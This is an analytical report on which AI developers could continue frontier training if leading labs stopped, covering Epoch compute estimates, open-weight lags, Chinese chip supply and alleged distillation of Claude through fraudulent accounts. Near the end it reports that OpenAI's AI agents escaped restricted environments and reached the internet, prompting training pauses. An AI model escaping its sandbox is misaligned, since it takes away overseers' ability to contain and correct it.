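In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably taken at least 1e25 FLOP to train, beginning with GPT-4 in March 2023. American companies made 26 of them. Alibaba joined the 12 developers on the list in September 2025 with Qwen3-Max. The figures for Qwen3-Max and Grok 4 come from a later table by Epoch AI, and the others date from mid-2025.

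| Developer | Country | First model above 1e25 | Largest estimate (FLOP) | Epoch's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | US | Grok-2, 2024 | Grok 4, 5.0e26 | Speculative |
| Anthropic | US | Claude 3 Opus, 2024 | Claude Opus 4, 1.5e26 | Speculative |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-4, 2023 | GPT-4.5, 6.4e25 | Low |
| Meta | US | Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | Llama 4 Behemoth, 5.2e25 | High, but training was unfinished |
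| Google | US | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, 2023 | Same model, 5.0e25 | Low |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-4, 2024 | GLM-4-Plus, 3.6e25 | Low |
| ByteDance | China | Doubao-pro, 2024 | Same model, 2.5e25 | High |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large, 2024 | Mistral Large 2, 2.1e25 | Low |
| Nvidia | US | Nemotron-4 340B, 2024 | Same model, 1.8e25 | High |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3-Max, 2025 | Same model, 1.5e25 | Speculative |
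| Huawei | China | Pangu Ultra, 2025 | Same model, 1.1e25 | High |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | Metabrain, 2024 | Same model, 1.1e25 | Low |
| Inflection | US | Inflection-2, 2023 | Same model, 1.0e25 | High |

Epoch is most confident in its estimates of training compute when a developer has published the model's size and the amount of training data. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word). Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens, so it used about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8e25 FLOP.

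For many closed models, Epoch has to estimate training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve for each benchmark that relates compute to score, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute that matches the closed model's score on each curve and takes the median across benchmarks. When Epoch tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6e24 FLOP, but the true figure was 1.0e24. GLM-4-Plus is on the list because of such an estimate. The method will also overestimate the compute of any model trained specifically to do well on benchmarks.

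The edge of the list is therefore blurry. Epoch named 22 more models that it thought were below 1e25 but couldn't rule out.

A developer on the list may not be able to train such a model today. Inflection trained one in 2023, but Microsoft hired most of its staff the next year. Microsoft isn't on the list, although Epoch reviewed its releases thoroughly and the company owned about 3 million H100e at the end of 2025. It may be absent only because it was content to use OpenAI's models.

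### Developers above 1e26 FLOP

xAI is the only developer for which there is good evidence of training runs above 1e26 FLOP. Epoch first estimated Grok 3's training compute at 4.6e26 FLOP and later lowered the estimate to 3.5e26, still far above the threshold. Grok 4's training run was probably larger, though Epoch labels its estimate speculative.

Anthropic's place depends on Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Epoch thought training the model had probably taken between 5e25 and 2e26 FLOP, mainly because it was larger than an earlier Claude model whose approximate cost was known. A later Epoch table gives no compute figure for it.

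OpenAI probably passed the 1e26 FLOP threshold with GPT-4.5. Test scores suggest that the model used 6.4e25 FLOP, but the hardware evidence is more direct and implies at least 1.2e26. OpenAI then seems to have gone back below the threshold with GPT-5, which Epoch estimates at 6.6e25 FLOP.

Google has very likely passed 1e26 as well, given how many AI chips it has, but Epoch gives no figure for any Gemini model after 1.5 Pro. No model from a developer outside the US has a public estimate above 1e26. The highest Chinese figure, for GLM-4-Plus, is about a third of that.

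### Why a fixed threshold fills up

The number of models above any fixed threshold grows quickly. Epoch AI counted two models above 1e23 FLOP in 2020 and more than 40 released in 2023 alone. GPT-4 was the only known model above 1e25 FLOP when it came out, and two years later there were about 30.

Epoch AI's May 2025 projection extends this pattern to 1e26. Epoch first estimates each year's largest training run from spending on hardware, computing speed per dollar, and the length of the run. It then estimates how other models compare with the largest, using the distribution of model sizes since 2010 and the number of models near the frontier, meaning those with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. Finally, it draws as many models at random from the distribution as there are notable models released in a year, and counts those above 1e26.

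Epoch varied three of the inputs to produce three scenarios for 2030:

| Scenario | Cost of the largest cluster | Notable models a year | Models near the frontier a year | All models above 1e26 so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | 68 | 3 | 61 |
| Median | $200 billion | 162 | 11 | 235 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | 310 | 56 | 528 |

In the median scenario, 235 models have passed 1e26 by 2030, but only 11 a year are near the frontier. Part of the difference is that the larger number is cumulative, so a model stays in the count once it has passed 1e26. The threshold for being near the frontier rises each year as the largest training run grows.

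The growth of the largest run explains most of the rest. In February 2025, a run of 1e26 FLOP was between a fifth and a third as large as Grok 3's. If the largest runs have grown four- to fivefold a year since Grok 4, a run of that size is now 2% to 3% as large as the largest. At 4.6-fold growth a year, the rate in Epoch's median scenario, it would be about 0.02% as large by the start of 2030. The minimum for a model near the frontier has risen from 5e25 FLOP in mid-2025 to about 4e26 or 5e26 now, so a company that repeated Grok 4's training run today would only just qualify.

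There also isn't enough compute for many models to be near the top. In Epoch's median scenario, a year's notable models together use only about five times as much compute as the largest one.

The historical median of three models near the frontier each year is a weak guide to any particular year. Epoch found a slight upward trend of 11% a year, which implies six or seven such models in 2025. That year, five models from three developers had public compute estimates above a tenth of Grok 4's: Grok 3, Grok 4 itself, GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Google probably had at least one too, so the trend seems about right so far.

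The projection for 1e26 is harder to check. Epoch expected about 10 models above that threshold by the start of 2026 and 30 by the start of 2027. The public record supports four at most, and two of those, GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4, are uncertain. Few recent models have estimates, so this doesn't show that Epoch was wrong. A 1e26 run lasting 100 days would take less than 2% of the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The true number is probably well above four, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it is close to 30.

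### Small training runs with high scores

Training compute is a poor guide to which developers have good models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took an estimated 5.8e24 FLOP to train, about 1/86 of Grok 4's compute. Yet Epoch AI scores it slightly higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, at 148.2 to Grok 4's 147.4. The index combines many benchmark results into one score, scaled so that GPT-5 gets 150.

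Better training methods can explain only part of this. Published estimates imply that they cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. Even the fastest rate would cut it by a factor of only 2.5 in the six and a half months between the two models.

Grok 4 also seems to have used its compute inefficiently. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI trained it on more data than any other model, but reviewers didn't find it markedly better than smaller ones such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked improvements other laboratories had made.

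Many Chinese developers also use a design that saves compute by running only part of the model for each token. One of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion at a time, and Epoch estimates that it took 4.8e24 FLOP to train. The evidence on distillation bears on how much of the remaining difference comes from copying from the leaders' models.

### The followers ranked by score

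Epoch's index offers a snapshot of the field at the end of May 2026:

| Developer | Model | Release in 2026 | Score | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 159.4 | 155.8–167.5 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 156.6 | 154.4–164.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 156.2 | 153.1–164.1 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April | 155.1 | 151.5–163.7 |
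| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | 20 April | 150.2 | 147.0–159.1 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 7 April | 149.9 | 147.6–157.1 |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score of any model when it came out in November 2025, as did Gemini 3.1 Pro the following February. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped, Google would have very little catching up to do.

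Meta was also close to the frontier. Its Muse Spark model reached a level that Claude Opus 4.6 had passed two months earlier. Muse Spark is better evidence of Meta's ability than the older Llama models.

SpaceXAI has shown more skill at building large clusters than at making the best model. Grok 4 scored about the same as OpenAI's o3, which was three months old and probably took much less compute to train. Elon Musk has admitted that the much newer Grok 4.8 isn't as good as Anthropic's competing model. But SpaceXAI has trained at the largest known scale and keeps releasing models, a combination no developer outside the US can match.

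Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai are too close to rank with confidence, and all have released or announced newer models since the spring. DeepSeek belongs in the same group. Its V3.2 model scored 146.5 in December 2025. In British government tests of hacking skills, its newer V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on short tasks, but in a longer simulated attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model.

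There is less evidence about ByteDance and Xiaomi. ByteDance used an estimated 2.5e25 FLOP to train Doubao-pro in 2024, several times the available estimates for later DeepSeek and Moonshot models. Xiaomi began releasing large open-weight models only in late 2025, but it probably belongs with the leading Chinese developers.

Mistral is further behind. Mistral Medium 3 scored about 135 in May 2025, when DeepSeek's R1, which scored 139, had already been available for more than three months. Mistral has released newer models, so its position may have improved.

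In early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could make models at or near the frontier: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and perhaps Meta and xAI. He added one Chinese company, DeepSeek, and said its future depended on how many chips it could get. His American list still looks right. The main change since then is that several other Chinese developers now perform about as well as DeepSeek.

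### How to read a lag in months

Epoch estimates that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the best model in the world wasn't significantly better. The lag for that day is the time since that date.

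The measured lag depends on how Epoch defined "significantly better." Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it won in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test favors the followers. If Epoch had required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag would have been six months.

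Kimi K2.6 is an example of the stricter version. It scored 151.6 at its release on 20 April 2026. The frontier had passed that level with Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind at release. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out.

Small differences in score can change the measured lag by months. GLM-5.1 scored 149.9, just below GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. If GLM-5.1 had scored a tenth of a point higher, it would have beaten GPT-5 and its lag would have been at least two months shorter.

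The gap in scores averaged 8 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the estimate of four months may understate how far behind the followers are.

Other methods give different lags. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put open-weight models an average of three months behind from 2023 to October 2025. Chinese models, open and closed, trailed American ones by an average of seven months over about the same period, and the lag ranged from four to 14 months. For that comparison, Epoch treated two models as equal only if their scores were within one point.

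The lag can also be short while the gap in scores is large, if the leaders have just made a big advance. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses a different index and measures lag from the date a closed model first reached the same score. By that measure, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June 2026, but it scored 51 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60.

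### Cyber skills and unfamiliar tests

Governments test hacking more closely than most other skills, and open-weight models lag somewhat further behind closed ones there. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws, and ran longer simulated attacks on computer networks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported that GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short tasks. In a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. In 2025, AISI had found lags of six to ten months.

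AISI is more confident in the short tasks because it has fewer simulated networks. It also warns that the result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large advances that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag on cyber skills at six to seven months as of October 2026. It lists Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. Lyptus Research estimates a lag of 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

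These results suggest that Epoch's four-month figure is too low for at least some skills. One likely reason is that open-weight developers train harder towards public benchmarks. Epoch notes that their models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions developers can't see. Epoch's own test of furniture assembly uses 60 photos from three builds, and few developers are likely to have trained for it. Open-weight models were about seven months behind on that test in September.

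### Why a lag doesn't predict who would take the lead

Chinese developers' lag of about half a year measures how long they take to reach a level that someone else has already reached, so it doesn't show whether or when they would overtake OpenAI and Anthropic if those two stopped. To overtake them, Chinese developers would need improvements that nobody had yet demonstrated, and probably much larger training runs than any they are known to have completed.

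Followers have kept up for years as the leaders advanced. But every model that has led Epoch's index since 2023 came from the US, so there is no example yet of a Chinese developer leading.

A halt would also change the conditions that produced the lag. Followers might gain engineers and chips from the leaders, and a fixed target would become cheaper to reach as training methods improved. But followers would no longer have new frontier models to learn from. It is hard to say whether these changes would shorten or lengthen the lag overall, so it is at best a rough guide to when followers would match the leaders' last released models.

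Leading developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or commercial reasons, which makes followers look closer to them than they are. Followers and governments can also have unreleased models. Epoch's database includes only publicly known models, so a secret programme wouldn't appear in it, and other models often become known only some time after their training ends.

### How many developers have shown they can do it

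According to Epoch's estimates, twelve active developers have trained a model above 1e25 FLOP: six American, four Chinese, one French and one Saudi. Only xAI has clearly passed 1e26, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Google probably have too. xAI is also the only developer with a public estimate above 5e26, and no developer has one above 5e27.

If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped, three developers that have worked at or near the frontier would remain: Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek have stayed roughly half a year behind the frontier on most measures, and ByteDance and Xiaomi may be about as close. So four to six Chinese developers could plausibly match the leaders' last released models, but none has publicly shown that it can train at even a tenth of the scale of Grok 4.

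## Whether open-weight developers depend on chips and models they do not control

Nobody can recall an open-weight model once its developer has published it, because everyone who downloaded it keeps a copy. But to train its next model, the developer needs chips that other companies could refuse to sell or rent to it, and several developers seem to have relied on the leaders' models as well. If those dependencies are strong, a halt by the leaders would weaken many of the companies most likely to carry on.

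Six of the main open-weight developers are Chinese: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and Xiaomi. Meta and Nvidia are American, and Mistral is French. The list can change because publishing weights is a business decision that a company can reverse. Epoch AI gives the example of Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, championed open models in 2024. By April 2026, Meta reportedly planned to keep its next model closed and offer open versions "eventually". Alibaba has also shown signs of moving towards closed models.

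### Whose chips trained the latest models

Accounts differ on which chips DeepSeek used for V4, perhaps because they describe different parts of the work. DeepSeek said when it released a preview in April 2026 that it had optimised the model for Huawei's Ascend chips. According to Tech Buzz China, Reuters later reported that Ascend chips had done some of the training, but Huawei's statement didn't specify which stage. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay in favour of tighter export controls, cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on advanced American chips that the US bans from sale to China.

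Both accounts could be true if DeepSeek used Nvidia chips for pre-training and Ascend chips for some of the later work. Tech Buzz China thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot still reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important runs. If DeepSeek holds smuggled chips, no cloud provider can cut off its access to them, but it can't legally replace them or get Nvidia to service them.

The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba trains its flagship models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which Anthropic also mentions. In May, when Anthropic was writing, US export law covered sales of chips but not remote access to them. Alibaba also has chips in China, but the ones it uses for its best models belong to others and are in countries where the US government has influence.

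MiniMax and Z.ai are so small that owning their chips would make little difference. At $2 per chip-hour, MiniMax's R&D compute spending in the first nine months of 2025 would have paid for about 11,000 H100s running around the clock, and Z.ai's in the first half of the year for about 21,000. A 5e26 FLOP run would take more than three and a half years on 11,000 H100s and almost two years on 21,000. Even with the money they have raised since, both companies would need far more chips. Mistral would also need far more compute, since its largest run with a public estimate used about 4% as much as Grok 4's.

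Meta is less dependent on suppliers because it owns one of the world's largest fleets of AI chips. A supplier could slow the fleet's growth but couldn't take back the chips Meta already has. Nvidia rents some of the compute it uses for training, but it also decides who gets the world's most popular AI chips and could keep more for itself.

### Training on Chinese chips

Chinese companies often announce that a model runs on domestic chips, but they usually mean inference, which is easier than training. During inference, a chip spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory, and separate groups of chips can serve separate users. Training takes far more arithmetic, and because all the chips work on one model, one slow or broken machine can hold up thousands of others.

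Huawei's chips are further behind Nvidia's in training models than in serving users. Tech Buzz China estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of about three Ascend 950DTs, Huawei's newest chip, when serving users, and of eight to ten in training. These estimates come from engineering models, not side-by-side tests, but the difference between training and serving is large enough that it would remain even if the estimates were off by a fair amount.

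DeepSeek has already shown that it can run models on Ascends. Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* reported in December 2026 that the company serves V4.1-Flash to large numbers of users on Ascend 950s and has published the software it uses. Global Times is a state newspaper with an interest in good news about Chinese chips, but other companies can inspect the code and try it themselves. The code is for inference, so it reveals little about training.

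The most specific remarks about Huawei's hardware come from a leaked transcript of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, answering investors' questions in private in July 2026. In the transcript, Liang says DeepSeek has an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek paused its next fundraising round after the transcript spread online and that Liang was frustrated that the discussions had become public, which suggests the transcript is at least partly genuine.

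Tech Buzz China finds Liang's four-to-one ratio reasonable for inference but far too favourable to Huawei for large-scale training. It calculates that 16,000 Ascends could serve DeepSeek's current customer traffic and handle much of its post-training. They would be of limited use for pre-training. Tech Buzz China estimates that pre-training Moonshot's Kimi K3 took about 2.4e25 FLOP, assuming that Moonshot used as much data as a comparable Chinese model. Its estimates, scaled to 16,000 of the newest Ascends, imply that a run of that size would take about five months and one of 5e26 FLOP nearly nine years.

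Post-training has gone further. *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026) reported in June that, according to the Shenzhen government, the team had used a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs to adjust all the model's parameters. If the claim is right, this was real training, which is harder than generating text, but the team started with a model that DeepSeek had already pre-trained. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) covered the same work and still described Chinese chipmakers as struggling with training.

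### Meituan's 50,000 chips

The best evidence for pre-training on domestic chips is LongCat-2.0, a 1.6-trillion-parameter model that Meituan says it trained on more than 50,000 of them. The training run was smaller than these two numbers suggest.

LongCat uses about 48 billion of its parameters for each token, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. The usual formula for training compute gives 6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion = 1.0e25 FLOP, about a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4.

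The chips Meituan used were probably weak as well. Meituan didn't name them, but it said they had less memory than an Nvidia H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That rules out the Ascend 910C, which has 128 gigabytes, and suggests they were the older 910B or something similar. Fifty thousand 910Bs have about as much computing power as 17,000 H100s, less than half that of 50,000 910Cs.

Tech Buzz China assumed 30% utilisation, which Huawei has reported for a run on about 6,000 chips, and allowed for time lost to failures. On those assumptions, LongCat's final run would have taken about 33 days. A run as large as Grok 4's would take the same cluster four and a half years.

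Meituan also says that it never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model, which would be impressive on a cluster of this size. Outsiders cannot verify this, and Meituan hasn't published the run's duration, utilisation or failure rate. However, the amount of computing, the number of chips and the memory limit are consistent with one another, and Tech Buzz China considers the account technically feasible. In independent tests, LongCat performs about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, well below the leading models.

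It is therefore fair to say that Chinese developers can pre-train a large, competent model on domestic chips. DeepSeek may soon provide a better test of whether they can do so at the frontier. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relays a Chinese press report, based on several industry sources, that DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model on Ascends. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, adds that the Ascends would be the core training hardware. An earlier attempt by DeepSeek to train on Ascends failed, so the plan isn't much evidence that this one will succeed.

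This time DeepSeek is preparing more thoroughly. Huawei engineers work in DeepSeek's offices and use DeepSeek's advice on chip design, according to Exame's *DeepSeek ajuda Huawei a desenhar chips* (2026), which relays a report by The Information. DeepSeek has also published software for calculation and communication on Ascend chips. But it measured the communication software's performance on an experimental system it had tuned by hand. Exame also points out that tests of components don't show how well a full training run would work.

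DeepSeek plans a data centre with at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips, according to a Bloomberg report cited in DonanımHaber's *DeepSeek, Huawei'nin yeni yapay zekâ çiplerini tasarlamasına yardımcı oluyor*. Each chip is about half as fast as an H100, so the site would be equivalent to about 80,000 H100s. If a cluster of that size worked as well as the smaller one in Tech Buzz China's model, it could complete a K3-sized run in about two weeks and a 5e26 FLOP run in about ten and a half months. The larger run could plausibly take anywhere from seven months to two and a half years.

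Huawei would first have to deliver the chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 accelerators in 2026, excluding older 910Cs and chips with slower memory, and DeepSeek's order would take half of them. Chips from other Chinese makers could run experiments and serve customers, which would free Ascends for the main training run.

### How distillation works

Chips are only half of the question, because several Chinese developers have allegedly used American models to train their own.

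In distillation, a developer sends a large number of tasks to a stronger model, called the teacher. It saves the answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them, and discards those that fail a check, for instance running the code or comparing a sum with the known result. It then trains its own model, the student, to predict the teacher's text one token at a time. The student learns to write as the teacher would without receiving the teacher's parameters.

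Strictly speaking, distillation means training a student model on the probabilities a teacher model assigns to every possible next token, but companies now use the word for training on the teacher's text alone. The teacher can also score the student's outputs or generate new exercises for it.

Distillation is common and often legitimate. Developers use it to turn their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. The dispute is about competitors who distil a developer's models without permission.

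### Anthropic's accusations and the replies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). In September, it extended the accusations to seven Chinese laboratories and gave much higher counts (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*).

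| Developer | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – |
| Z.ai | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

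The seventh laboratory, SenseTime, allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, and that Moonshot presented Claude's answers as its own model's.

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. In September, Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi didn't answer a request made outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's Commerce Ministry had recently said there was "no factual or legal basis" for accusations of industrial-scale distillation.

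In June, Anthropic told two US senators in a letter that Alibaba had collected 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba*. Alibaba had not replied when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported on the letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called distillation a standard technique and said the accusation was meant to hold China back. Distillation is a standard technique, but that doesn't address the alleged fake accounts.

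The US government made a similar accusation about Kimi K3 in July, and China insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reported that some independent researchers also objected, saying they saw no evidence for the claim, and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. The researchers objected before Anthropic published its September report.

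Anthropic isn't a neutral source, because it competes with the companies it accuses, lobbies for tighter export controls and was preparing to sell shares when it published the September report. Outsiders can't check its records, but its accusations are detailed, and China has reportedly opened investigations into DeepSeek and Moonshot (NDTV Profit, *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches*). The investigations seem to concern sensitive data that reached an American company, so they support the claim about redirected requests more than the claim about distillation.

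Large-scale distillation probably took place, but how much it helped is far less certain. An exchange isn't the same as a useful training example, and Anthropic says most of the exchanges in one Z.ai campaign served to clean up material Z.ai had already collected. Nobody has published a comparison of a Chinese model trained with Claude's outputs and the same model trained without them.

### Can distillation make up for a tenfold shortage of compute?

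Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. In April 2026, Epoch AI's Anson Ho asked whether developers that spend so much less could still compete at the frontier.

He considered three ways a developer with few chips could make up the difference: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the leaders' outputs. Only the first could put it ahead, because the other two depend on advances the leaders have already made. Each narrows the gap only if it helps that developer more than it helps the leaders. If both sides become three times as efficient, the gap is still tenfold.

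Ho doubts that laboratories with less compute invent faster, because testing ideas takes compute and some inventions only deliver their full benefit at large scale. Scarcity does encourage these laboratories to look for more efficient methods, and DeepSeek has developed several admired techniques.

Copying the leaders' methods works better. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. But even a developer that understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would make further progress during that time. The leaders can also copy poorer rivals, most easily when those rivals publish their models.

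Ho thought distillation looked most promising. Part of his evidence came from DeepSeek, which used its R1 reasoning model to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
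| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. By Ho's reading, it cut the pre-training compute needed for a given MATH score by a factor of a hundred or more, but for GPQA only by several times. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 95% as high as its teacher on MATH and 69% as high on GPQA. Ho also looked at Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, though distillation was only one part of its training. He concluded that distillation probably cuts compute several-fold, but not tenfold, across a broad range of skills, and described his evidence as limited.

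Ho was comparing companies' whole compute budgets, including experiments, so his claim can hold even though Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4's score with a tiny fraction of its training compute. A developer can match one old model with very little compute and still be unable to keep up with new ones.

The alleged scale of distillation has grown since Ho wrote. He thought MiniMax might have obtained 100 billion tokens from its 13 million exchanges, whereas about 4 billion had been enough to distil R1. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were equally long, they contained about 1.2 trillion tokens. Perhaps that much data saves more than Ho expected. But his conclusion has held up in one respect, because even distillation on this scale hasn't brought open-weight developers level with the leaders. Their best models were still about half a year behind on several tests in the summer and autumn.

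His analysis assumes, however, that the leaders keep advancing. If they stopped, a developer with a tenth of their compute might still catch up, even if that shortage would keep it from winning a race. If training methods keep improving 1.8- to 5.3-fold a year, the developer would need between 17 months and four years to reach the level at which the leaders stopped. If distillation cut the compute it needed by a factor of three, it would need between nine months and two years. Those rates may already partly reflect distillation, though, and progress could slow without the leaders' research.

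### What a halt would take away

If every American leader stopped, followers would lose their supply of better teacher models. No student in the R1 experiment outscored its teacher on any of the three tests. If OpenAI and Anthropic stopped but Google and Meta didn't, the loss would be small, since a developer can change teachers. Z.ai reportedly switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model in 2026, when safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable model hindered its attempts to copy hacking skills.

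Followers would also eventually learn less about new methods. For a year or so, engineers leaving the leading firms might bring more ideas than before. After that they would have fewer new ideas to share, though universities and open-weight developers would still publish research.

If the leaders stopped, the greatest loss to other developers might be knowing that a method works before they try it. Other laboratories quickly followed OpenAI with reasoning models partly because OpenAI had shown that the approach worked. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon ran once one had done it. A developer at the front has no such reassurance, and might spend $600 million on a 5e26 FLOP run only to find that the new method fails at that scale. Google and Meta could absorb several such failures, but one might put a smaller company out of business.

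### What would remain

If the leaders stopped training new models, followers would keep much of what they need. The released weights would stay available, as would the answers developers have already collected from Claude and other models. If the leaders kept selling access to their existing models, followers could still use them as teachers, graders and programming assistants. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help build its internal training systems and to research new model designs. That kind of help doesn't require a new version of Claude every few months. The leaders could make access harder, though. Anthropic already summarises Claude's reasoning and can require users it finds suspicious to prove their identity.

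Followers could also continue with reinforcement learning, their best route past the leaders' last models. When a program can check the result, as in much of mathematics and coding, a model can improve by trial and error without a teacher model. DeepSeek has its own well-known algorithm for this. Ho thinks developers with little compute need this training anyway, because distillation alone is unlikely to produce good reasoning across many kinds of task.

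Huawei's chips are also better suited to reinforcement learning than to pre-training, because most of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts, which is much like serving users. A Chinese developer could therefore start from an existing open-weight model and improve it on domestic chips, without an American model or new Nvidia hardware. It could make useful progress that way for some time, but it would probably need a larger model to start from eventually, and then the shortage of training chips would hold it back again.

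Chinese developers are worried about that shortage even without a halt. Z.ai's Tang Jie has said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

### How many could continue unaided

Meta is the only open-weight developer that could now sustain a programme of 5e27 FLOP runs with its own chips and without the leaders' models. Nvidia is a possible second, but it would have to keep many chips it now sells, and its models are well behind the best.

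No Chinese open-weight developer has shown that it could sustain frontier-scale training unaided, even with runs of 5e26 FLOP. A programme of that size needs between 180,000 and 420,000 H100 equivalents, and DeepSeek's planned data centre would provide about 80,000. Alibaba may have enough chips if it counts those it rents abroad. DeepSeek could probably sustain runs the size of Kimi K3's on domestic chips alone once Huawei has delivered its order, but those runs use about a twentieth of Grok 4's compute.

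That leaves one or two open-weight developers, both American. If Meta keeps its best models closed, at most one remains.

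## What pauses and chip restrictions show about who would carry on

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training in 2026, which gave their rivals a brief chance to gain on them. Chinese developers have worked for four years under US export controls that keep them short of chips. These two cases are the nearest we have so far to a test of a long halt by the leaders.

### The pauses of 2026

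OpenAI paused training twice after its AI agents escaped from restricted environments and reached the internet. In July, Sam Altman said the first escape had forced the company to pause model training, according to Axios. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) shows that the pause covered only part of the company's work. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, but other work continued. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Five days later, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, it announced that a more capable, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems.

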